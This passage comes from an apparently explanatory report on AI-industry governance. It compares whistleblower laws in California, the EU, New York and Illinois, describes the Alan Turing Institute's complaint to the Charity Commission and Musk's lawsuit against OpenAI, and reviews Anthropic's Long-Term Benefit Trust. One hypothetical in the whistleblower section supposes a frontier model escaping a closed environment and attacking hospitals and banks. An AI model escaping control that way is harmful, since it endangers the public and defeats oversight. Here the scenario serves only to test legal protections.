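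Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 does not specify back pay or damages and still lets companies require private arbitration. Employees may still obtain damages under other California laws, but Luskin expects long disputes over which remedies are available. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, while a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of $1 million. Retaliating against an employee who noticed a breach could therefore cost a company much less than the breach.

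The burden of proof is the part of the law that most favours employees. The employee has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A general statement about mishandling sensitive information, like OpenAI's after the October 2026 dismissals, would not be enough. But the employee must first show that they made the right kind of report to one of the permitted recipients.

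### How the bill narrowed

The July 2025 version covered more people. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), it protected any employee of a large developer, as well as contractors. Under that version, developers also could not stop outside firms that assessed catastrophic risks for them from reporting their findings to the authorities.

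By early September the bill protected only employees in risk roles and no longer included the clause on outside firms. In its analysis of 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of contractors among changes made to address opponents' concerns. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, could not recall the reasons for the late amendments. His communications director said they came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, the San Francisco Public Press reported, but Wiener's office would not say who had requested which changes.

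One change went the other way, lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July text to more than 50 in the final law. However, the July text counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and it included cyberattacks in which a model only assisted.

### The European Union, New York and Illinois

The European Union relies on a general law, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which member states implement through national legislation. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to reports of violations of the Act, and has applied since 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors, former staff, job applicants, volunteers, shareholders and directors. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for a whistleblower's report. LawAI thinks this protection would be valuable in the San Francisco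 area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects reports of breaches of law, so in principle, like most American laws, it does not cover warnings about dangers that break no law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a developer that knowingly ignores a serious danger is probably breaking the law. The directive is less help to most employees of American companies, because national employment laws in Europe are unlikely to protect someone whose job is in San Francisco.

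New York's RAISE Act, its law on frontier models, originally protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped these protections entirely. The loss is limited because Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, unless an exception applies, such as an imminent and serious danger to the public.

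The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, also takes effect in January 2027. Its whistleblower section closely follows California's and adds Illinois's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of reports. But it omits California's rules on the burden of proof, temporary orders and lawyers' fees, and the Act creates no private right to sue over violations. An employee who suffers retaliation would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill also amended that Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations. Since 2025 the general Act has also covered good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so Illinois protects employees outside risk roles more than SB 315 alone would.

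The Illinois law appears to have a drafting error. It exempts whistleblowers' reports from public records requests, but cites Section 30, which is unrelated, instead of Section 20, which covers whistleblowers. A court would probably read the exemption as lawmakers intended, but they should still correct the citation, because a published report could reveal who wrote it.

| | California, SB 53 | EU directive | New York, section 740 | Illinois, SB 315 |
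|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees in risk roles | Almost anyone with a work connection | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Employees in risk roles |
| What | Catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, now including the AI Act | Violations of law, or substantial and specific danger | Catastrophic danger or violations of SB 315 |
| To whom | Managers, Attorney General, federal authorities | Employer or authorities; the public in limited cases | Supervisors or public bodies | As in California, plus the emergency agency |
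| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief | Reasonable cause |
| Remedy | Lawsuit, temporary order, lawyers' fees | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Lawsuit, including reinstatement and back pay | Depends on the general Whistleblower Act |
| Reason for dismissal | Employer must prove it once the employee shows a link | Employer must prove it | Employer may defend itself by showing another reason | Not specified |

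### Proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover AI staff throughout the United States. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum level of deaths or damage. It would also stop companies from forcing whistleblowers into arbitration through agreements signed before the dispute. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" test for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe.

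In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them their best chance of a vote. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections. All of these were still proposals in August. On 3 December Congress was still considering what to put in the defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's report on chip export controls. The amendment will take effect only if it is in the version that becomes law.

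Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added contractors, but Luskin had read Grassley's original bill as already covering them. Either version would be broader than SB 53. A federal law would matter more if Congress overrode state AI laws, as the White House urged in March 2026, because SB 53's protections could disappear with the rest of the statute.

### The same warning from four people

Suppose tests suggest that a large frontier developer's new model could escape a closed environment and attack hospitals and banks on its own, causing more than $1 billion in damage. The developer's managers know this and decide to continue testing. Four people each send the same well-founded warning to the state attorney general: a risk evaluator at the company, an engineer who builds its training software, a self-employed contractor who works there, and an employee of a small research nonprofit that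 has seen the results. In one version the managers have broken no law, and in the other they have ignored a pause that the company's published framework required.

| Who warns | California, no law broken | California, framework broken | New York, no law broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluator | SB 53 | SB 53 and the general law | Section 740 |
| Engineer | Probably no statute | The general law | Section 740 |
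| Contractor | No statute | Probably no statute | Section 740 |
| Nonprofit employee | No statute | The general law, against the nonprofit only | Probably no statute |

The evaluator is protected in every case, but in New York may have to tell a supervisor first. The engineer in California could argue that training software affects the risk of losing control of a model, which would make the engineer a covered employee, but might not know whether the argument works until a judge rules on it. Luskin points to another possible claim, because California's courts let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy. The engineer would do well to check before reporting whether the company has also broken its framework, because the general law would then protect the engineer more clearly.

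Contractors in California are in the weakest position. AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so a contractor may be the first person to see a problem. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee.

SB 53's whistleblower rules do not apply to the nonprofit, which has trained no frontier model, but California's general whistleblower law applies to it as an employer. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a state appeal court held that this law also covers reports about violations by third parties, so the nonprofit could not lawfully punish its employee for reporting the developer's breach. New York's section 740 concerns the conduct of a person's own employer, so it probably would not help. British law is broader on this point and protects workers who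 report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety. It also covers reports to regulators such as the one that received a complaint from Alan Turing Institute staff about their employer.

None of this would stop the developer from retaliating against the nonprofit itself by ending its access to models or cancelling a contract. The clause on outside firms in the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have given the nonprofit some protection by preventing the developer from using a contract to keep it quiet.

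### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

No court has yet applied these laws to an AI company in a reported judgment, so the best evidence on how whistleblowers fare comes from outside the AI industry. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a charity that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation and what happened. They gave a range when the sources were unclear.

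The typical whistleblower was in their mid-forties, well educated, and a mid-level employee or executive of a large organisation. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and 27% to 37% suffered harassment. At least four (13%) received death threats. Whistleblowing helped the careers of 17% to 30%, although that group includes the campaigner Erin Brockovich, who became famous.

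At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons. At least a third also had a grudge, which suggests that officials should not dismiss a report because its author is angry with the employer. Three common deterrents were fear of retaliation (43% to 83%), social pressure (47% to 77%) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (40% to 83%). SB 53 mainly addresses the fear of retaliation. It does less to address the doubt that anyone would act, because the Attorney General has no clear power to act on dangers that are lawful.

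The sample contains only people who reported successfully, which seriously limits its use in designing a law because it cannot show what would have persuaded those who kept quiet. To compensate, Beri and Baker collected what they could about colleagues who knew and said nothing, but it was too little to publish as data. Nearly three quarters of the cases were American, and with only 30 cases, each person accounts for more than three percentage points. Fame also distorts some results more than others, including the share who sought anonymity. Only four of the 30 did, probably because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to appear on a list of notable ones.

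### Rewards, anonymity and secrets

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty that results from their information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays 10% to 30%. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers in their sample used a legal process that could have paid them, so it is weak evidence on whether rewards work. Beri and Baker also cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report. The reward has to be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise an employee and employer could agree to break the law, pay the fine and share the profit.

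SB 53 offers whistleblowers no financial reward, and adding one worth 10% to 30% of the penalty would do little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the reward would be at most $100,000 to $300,000, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo risked equity worth about $1.7 million when he left OpenAI. The reward would also depend on a violation, so a person who reported a lawful danger would receive nothing. Rewards therefore cannot close the gap that makes AI different from finance, which is that serious dangers may be lawful.

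Rewards also attract bad tips. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. A tip that earns no award is not necessarily false, but someone still has to read it. Critics say that only 30 to 50 people do this work, which is roughly 500 to 800 tips each. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed, because a company that expects fines whatever it does has less reason to obey the law. Regulators therefore need expert staff, especially for AI, where a claim that a model might escape human control is harder to check than a false set of accounts. California would be wise to hire people who can judge such claims before it considers paying for them.

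Anonymity protects people before any retaliation happens, which is better than winning a lawsuit afterwards, but it works poorly in small teams. If only six people knew about a test result, their manager can probably guess who reported it, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to find out. An anonymous whistleblower may also struggle to prove retaliation, since the company can say it did not know who made the report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the Attorney General's office must keep the identity of callers to its whistleblower hotline confidential during its initial review, so LawAI is not quite right to criticise the law for requiring neither anonymity nor confidentiality when employees report to the state.

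The companies worried mainly about secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. He said the sponsors took seriously the laboratories' wish to protect their trade secrets.

The concern about secrets is reasonable, but limiting who may report is a poor way to meet it. A contractor who finds a dangerous flaw already knows the secret. The risk depends on whom the contractor tells, and SB 53 already allows reports only to people inside the company and public officials. It exempts the reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. Covering contractors and engineers on the same terms would give journalists and competitors no new access. It would create more work for the Attorney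 General, and some employees facing dismissal for poor work might file a report to gain protection. The employer would then have to prove its reasons, which a company with good records should be able to do.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody is liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees, but it does not cover reports of dangers that involve no suspected violation of law.

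The hardest case is an employee who has told the authorities and seen nothing happen. SB 53 does not protect employees who go to the press, even in an emergency. The European directive protects them in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. *A Right to Warn* left open who decides that a process has failed. A deadline partly answers that question, but a company may release its next model before three months have passed.

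## Taking a dispute to a regulator or a court

Whistleblower laws protect people who report a problem, but do not let them hold an organisation to its purpose. That requires a regulator willing to act, or a lawsuit by someone with legal standing. Staff at the Alan Turing Institute took their concerns to a regulator in 2025. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, to which he had given about $38 million.

### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

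Shareholders can sue directors who misuse a company's money. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help may be the entire public, so in the United States enforcing its purpose falls mainly to the state attorney general. Attorneys general have many other duties, and courts have slowly allowed a few other people to sue.

In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided that Musk's case could go to trial. Her ruling, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, explains how California came to let people other than the Attorney General enforce a charitable trust, which is property held for a charitable purpose. Only the Attorney General could do so until 1964, when the state's Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "sufficient special interest", such as trustees, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*. The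 court worried that members of the public would harass charities with lawsuits. Trustees were a safer choice because they are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs.

Staff at a California nonprofit rarely have standing to sue over a breach of its charitable trust. Section 5142 of the state's Corporations Code gives that right to the Attorney General, directors, officers and people with a contractual or property interest in the charity's assets. An employment contract entitles a researcher to wages, but does not normally create an interest in those assets. The Attorney General can let somebody else bring a case under state supervision, but may refuse. A researcher who thinks a nonprofit has abandoned its mission can therefore complain to the Attorney General or try to persuade a director to sue.

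A director who wants to sue has to act quickly, because the other directors can vote to remove them. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that directors who sue while in office may continue the case after losing their seats. This protection does not extend to directors who leave without having sued, as Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did when they left OpenAI's board in 2023.

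Donors face a different obstacle, because they must show that their gift created a charitable trust. The *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, used to say that the person who created such a trust could not enforce it. The third version, from 2012, says that they can, and Gonzalez Rogers held that California follows it. But a gift creates a trust only if the donor gave it for a specific purpose, so money for a charity's general purposes does not count. In a 2005 case, a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on set terms, and the court let the donor sue over the university's failure to appoint a qualified person.

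A donor who gave Epoch AI money for general support, believing its staff shared their worries about AI, would probably fail this test. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from becoming a for-profit.

In England and Wales, the Charities Act 2011 allows a charity, any of its trustees, or a "person interested in the charity" to bring a case about how the charity is run. Residents can also sue over a local charity. The courts have taken "interested" to mean having a stake materially greater than, or different from, that of the general public, and donating does not normally create one. All of these claimants need permission from the Charity Commission or a High Court judge, and the Commission must normally refuse if it can deal with the matter itself. Only the Attorney General can sue without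 permission. An employee can take a complaint about dismissal to an employment tribunal, but the tribunal will not rule on whether the charity is serving its purposes.

For most staff of an English charity, the practical course is therefore to complain to the Commission, which is free. The same Act generally forbids the Commission from doing the trustees' job. It can decide whether trustees have met their legal duties, but not whether a different strategy would have been wiser.

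### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute is a general AI research charity, not one founded specifically to make AI safe, and the reported complaints were about money, leadership and culture. Its case is relevant here because staff complained to one authority after another, and the results are on record.

The institute had more than 400 employees and an income of £45 million in the year to March 2024, most of it from the government, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Its main grant, worth £100 million over five years, came from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of the public funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Outsiders criticised how the institute was run before its staff did. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported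 in April 2024 that independent experts saw clear value in the institute's work but thought its governance was holding it back.

Late in 2024, 93 employees of the Turing Institute signed a letter to its board saying they lacked confidence in the institute's leaders, according to the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat*. They sent it during a cost-cutting programme that included redundancies. The chief executive, Jean Innes, stayed in her post at the time.

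UKRI, the institute's funder, also received an anonymous complaint. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records a minister, Lord Vallance, telling the House of Lords that UKRI did not investigate it. Because the institute is an independent organisation, UKRI passed the complaint to the institute's own whistleblowing team, and later received the response to an independent review. The institute later said that an independent investigation of the complaint had found no concerns, but this was not an investigation by UKRI. The reviewer may have been fair, but the funder had sent the complaint back to the complainants' own employer.

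In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the chair of the Alan Turing Institute, Doug Gurr. Kyle wanted the institute to put defence and national security first, and suggested that it overhaul its leadership. He made further government investment conditional on the institute delivering this vision. English charity law lets trustees accept a funder's conditions, but they must decide for themselves that the work serves the charity's purposes. The institute's trustees had little room to disagree because most of its income was at stake. Gurr replied that the institute would step up its defence work, and acknowledged that recent months had been "challenging" for staff, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*.

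In August staff took eight concerns to the Charity Commission. They accused the leaders of misusing public funds, overseeing a "toxic internal culture" and failing to deliver the charity's mission, and warned that the institute could collapse if Kyle withdrew its funding. The Commission said it was assessing the concerns "to determine any regulatory role for us". Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers* adds that the Commission had reached no conclusions and stressed that it had not opened a statutory inquiry, its most serious kind of investigation. The Commission can suspend trustees or appoint an interim manager only after opening such an inquiry.

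Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reported that by 5 September the Commission had opened a compliance case, a less formal investigation, and Innes had announced that she would leave. She said the reorganisation she had led was nearly finished and that it was time for new leadership. The whistleblowers called her resignation a "first step" and wanted changes to the board as well. They may have hastened her departure, but Kyle, who controlled the funding, had called for new leaders before they went to the Commission.

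Gurr rejected the accusations in October, saying in the BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'* that a third party had independently investigated every concern and found "no substance" in any of them. He sympathised with staff who had had a "tough" time, but did not apologise. He also did not name the investigator, so outsiders could not judge how independent or thorough the work had been. The whistleblowers still worked at the institute and spoke only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. They said its reputation was "in tatters", but had not published evidence that would let readers decide between the two accounts.

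In March 2026 the Commission gave the trustees formal advice and closed the case. Such advice tells trustees how to meet their duties and is not in itself a finding of misconduct. The Commission's treatment of other charities helps to show how serious this outcome was. The Charity Commission's *Regulator concludes case into Sentebale* covers a dispute at a charity for young people in southern Africa, where several trustees and both founding patrons had resigned. The Commission blamed the weaknesses in management mainly on unclear roles and policies, and gave the charity an action plan. Withers' *Charity Commission concludes compliance case into Sentebale* (2025) notes that the Commission found no evidence of widespread bullying, but criticised "all parties" for letting the dispute play out in the media. The Commission was much harsher about an arts charity in *Regulator critical of former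 trustees at Coventry City of Culture Trust*, finding that the former trustees' poor oversight of the charity's finances amounted to misconduct or mismanagement.

The closure therefore gave little support to either side at the institute. The Commission thought the trustees needed advice, which fits badly with Gurr's claim that the concerns had no substance. However, trustees can need advice even when the accusations against them are exaggerated.

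The funder went further the following month. In UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the reviewers praised the institute's science but judged its strategy and value for money "not yet satisfactory". They recommended stronger governance and the return of outside scientific scrutiny, which staff critics may well have welcomed. Like Kyle, they also wanted a single mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. By 30 November 2026, reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

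### How OpenAI's founders fell out

Musk's lawsuit grew out of a negotiation in 2017. Two years earlier, he had founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever as a nonprofit that would not serve anyone's private gain. Musk and Altman co-chaired it, and Musk was one of its largest donors, giving $5 million at a time and paying its rent.

By 2017, OpenAI's founders doubted that donations could pay for developing artificial general intelligence. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned towards adding a for-profit company. Musk considered one too, but the founders could not agree on who would control it. OpenAI has said Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and to be chief executive. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the terms under discussion could leave him in sole control of the technology.

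Musk answered the same day that he had had enough. He said they could leave and start something of their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" by paying for them to create a start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk.

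Brockman also kept private notes, which Musk's lawyers called a diary. That September he described the negotiation as "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. In November, after he and Sutskever had met Musk and then discussed the future, Brockman wrote that they really wanted a "b-corp", a kind of for-profit company. He did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say one day that they had not been honest with him, and thought Musk would be right. In another note he wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without him.

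These notes are damaging because Brockman wrote them for himself at the time, when no lawsuit was expected. OpenAI has complained that Musk's side quoted them selectively, and they do show Brockman arguing with himself more than carrying out a settled plan. OpenAI was still a nonprofit three months later and remained one through 2018, and in January 2018 Brockman told Musk that it would try its best to stay one. The notes also support OpenAI's view that the founders were quarrelling about control as well as principle. Brockman wanted to get away from Musk, and thought that if they accepted Musk's terms they would lose their freedom to choose and "the economics".

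Musk proposed instead that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, which would pay for it. The others did not agree, and on 20 February 2018 he resigned from the board. He promised to keep donating and advising. He paid nearly $10 million more towards OpenAI's rent, the last of it in September 2020.

### The lawsuit

Musk sued in a California state court early in 2024, withdrew that case, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. He said he had made his gifts on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source, meaning free for others to use and modify. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust, defrauding him and enriching themselves unjustly, and accused Microsoft of knowingly helping them.

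OpenAI called the suit baseless and "part of his ongoing pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Its lawyers argued that Musk, who by then ran the rival company xAI, was trying to slow a competitor. That may well have been one of his motives, but OpenAI could still have broken a promise to him.

Musk asked the judge to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring until the trial. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused because, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported, it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed. She found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but insufficient on their own. She also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. But she said that if his donations had created a trust, the balance would favour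 him.

OpenAI then tried to have the case thrown out before trial, partly by arguing that Musk had no right to bring it. Much of the money he gave OpenAI had come through donor-advised funds, which are accounts run by organisations such as Fidelity. The donor gives up ownership of the money but can advise the organisation on which charities should receive it. OpenAI argued that Musk had lost any legal interest in the money when he paid it into the funds. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because Musk had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so. She wrote that a contrary ruling would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

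OpenAI also argued that the California statute on who may sue did not apply to it, because it was incorporated in Delaware. The judge replied that its headquarters, assets and main activities were in California. Courts may give the same answer to other nonprofits that operate in California but are incorporated elsewhere.

The order on FindLaw also explains why the judge let the claim against Microsoft proceed. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman described a commercial plan to Microsoft. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plan. He could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that its staff could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge thought a jury should consider the email, although it does not prove that Microsoft knew of a legal duty to Musk.

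Musk asked for Altman and Brockman to be removed from their posts and for OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company to be undone. He also sought damages, which Capital Brief's *California jury sides with OpenAI, finds Musk claims filed too late* put at more than $180 billion and The Decoder put at $134 billion. He had amended his list of remedies before the trial, so the reports may be drawing on different versions. OpenAI (2026) filed its response on 10 April. The trial began later that month and produced the sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal in 2023.

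### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers did not have to follow its verdict, but she accepted it at once. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said (Michigan Public, 2026).

The law sets deadlines so that people don't have to defend themselves against old complaints, after memories have faded and others have relied on what was done. Musk had three years to bring his main claim, from when he discovered the alleged wrong or should have discovered it. Since he sued in August 2024, he needed to show that he had no good reason to know of it before August 2021. He said that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he understood the full extent only when Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in 2023.

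Some evidence supported this. When OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, Altman told Musk that its investors "should never expect a profit". No evidence emerged before the trial that Altman had told him how high the cap on profits was (above $250 billion), or had told him that the nonprofit had transferred nearly all its intellectual property and all its employees to the subsidiary.

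The evidence against Musk was stronger. Altman had sent him draft terms for the subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement the following March, and Musk did not reply to either. When the subsidiary was announced, he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". By then he had reason to ask what had happened to his donation, but he waited almost four more years to sue.

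Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said the court had never ruled on the merits. He was right about the merits. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), the verdict form shows that the jury answered only questions about timing. It did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether he had attached the two conditions, whether OpenAI broke them, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves improperly. The verdict therefore supports neither Musk's statement that there is "no question" they stole a charity nor any suggestion that the jury cleared them.

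The judge's ruling that a donor like Musk may sue also survives. Other courts may find a federal trial judge's reading of California law persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

Musk announced on 19 May that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. The Decoder's article describes only this announcement, although its headline reports that he has already appealed. By early December, no news report of a filing or a ruling had appeared. One possible reason for the delay is that the judge had divided the case in two, and a party can normally appeal only once the court has dealt with both parts, unless the judge allows an earlier appeal on one. The second part includes Musk's competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims.

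Musk's prospects on appeal look poor. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and when he knew enough to sue is a question of fact. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers said the evidence was strong enough that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". He would have a better chance if he could show that she misstated the law on deadlines. Even if he won, he would probably get a new trial rather than the remedies he asked for.

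### The two routes compared

| | Staff complaint to the Charity Commission | Musk's federal lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 7 months | 21 months to the verdict |
| Cost to those complaining | No fee, but fear for their jobs | Very large legal bills |
| What became public | Accusations and denials | Private emails, notes and sworn testimony |
| Formal result | Advice to the trustees | The judge dismissed the claims as too late |

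The regulator was quicker, although the staff had already spent months raising the dispute with the board and the funder. The dispute lasted about 15 months, from the staff's letter to the board to the Commission's advice.

Neither side has published what the lawsuit cost, but Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* (2024) lists six law firms. An employee could hardly afford such a case, even with the right to bring it. The complaint to the Commission needed no lawyer, but the employees who wrote it still worked for the people they were accusing.

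The lawsuit revealed far more. American courts make each side hand over relevant documents before trial, which is how Brockman's notes came out, and witnesses then answer hostile questions under oath. The public learned about Altman's outside investments and the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo in the same way. Very little of this evidence affected the verdict, but regulators, journalists and OpenAI's staff would not otherwise have had it. The lawsuit also exposed people's private lives, including Zilis's, and each side chose the documents that hurt the other. The Commission can demand documents too, but it does not normally publish them.

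The effects of either route are harder to determine. The institute's chief executive left and its governance came under closer scrutiny, but a minister who controlled its funding was demanding both. The minister also got what he wanted on the question that most visibly divided the institute, whether to concentrate on defence. Musk won no remedy, and Altman and Brockman kept their jobs. Musk's suit may have put pressure on OpenAI in 2025, when the judge said she might side with him if he could prove a trust existed. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware were negotiating with the company at the same time, and they obtained concessions that Musk did not.

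Employees of an American nonprofit who think it has betrayed its purpose would usually do better to take their evidence to the attorney general than to look for a donor willing to sue. The attorney general does not have to prove a special interest in order to sue, and in California has ten years to bring a case over charitable assets. But employees cannot make the attorney general act, and if the office negotiates with the organisation instead, they have no right to take part.

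## Board structures designed to protect a mission

Regulators and courts usually get involved after an organisation's founders, donors or staff have fallen out. Some founders have tried to settle who controls the organisation much earlier, before investors could decide. Anthropic gave a trust the power to choose directors, and OpenAI gave that power to a nonprofit. DeepMind's founders relied on promises from Google when they sold it the company. The same questions apply to each arrangement: who appoints and removes the directors, who can stop a model's release, what information the overseers receive, and who can change the rules.

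### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. Several colleagues left around the same time, and seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group had strongly believed that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, and that this was not enough without work on making the models safe. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they objected to selling products. He said the disagreement was over how to do these things. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when you could leave with people you trusted and pursue your own.

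In a friendly announcement, OpenAI predicted that the new project would probably do more research and less product development. Ilya Sutskever's deposition in Musk's lawsuit suggests there was also a struggle over authority. According to the deposition, Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman dismissed. Both accounts could be true, because someone who thinks a company is careless about safety has good reason to want to run its research.

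OpenAI's prediction proved wrong, and Anthropic became one of its main commercial rivals. Anthropic needed billions of dollars from investors, so its founders had to decide who would hold the company to its purpose when safety and profit conflicted.

### A trust that elects directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may accept lower profits for the sake of safety. But shareholders normally elect directors, and they could choose people who never would. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, that lets them elect a growing number of directors. According to Anthropic, the increases depended on how much time had passed and how much money the company had raised.

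The trust has places for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

Anthropic's trust had four trustees in October 2026. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on defence and technology. None of them became known for work in AI safety, although Anthropic lists it among the trustees' fields of expertise. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like "a good governance body,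 not an AI safety body". Such trustees may be good at judging whether an executive is being honest with them, but they would need advisers who do not depend on Anthropic to judge a technical claim about a model's dangers.

The fifth seat became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who hopes for a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even without owning shares. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining the company would remove the doubt, though it might deter some good candidates.

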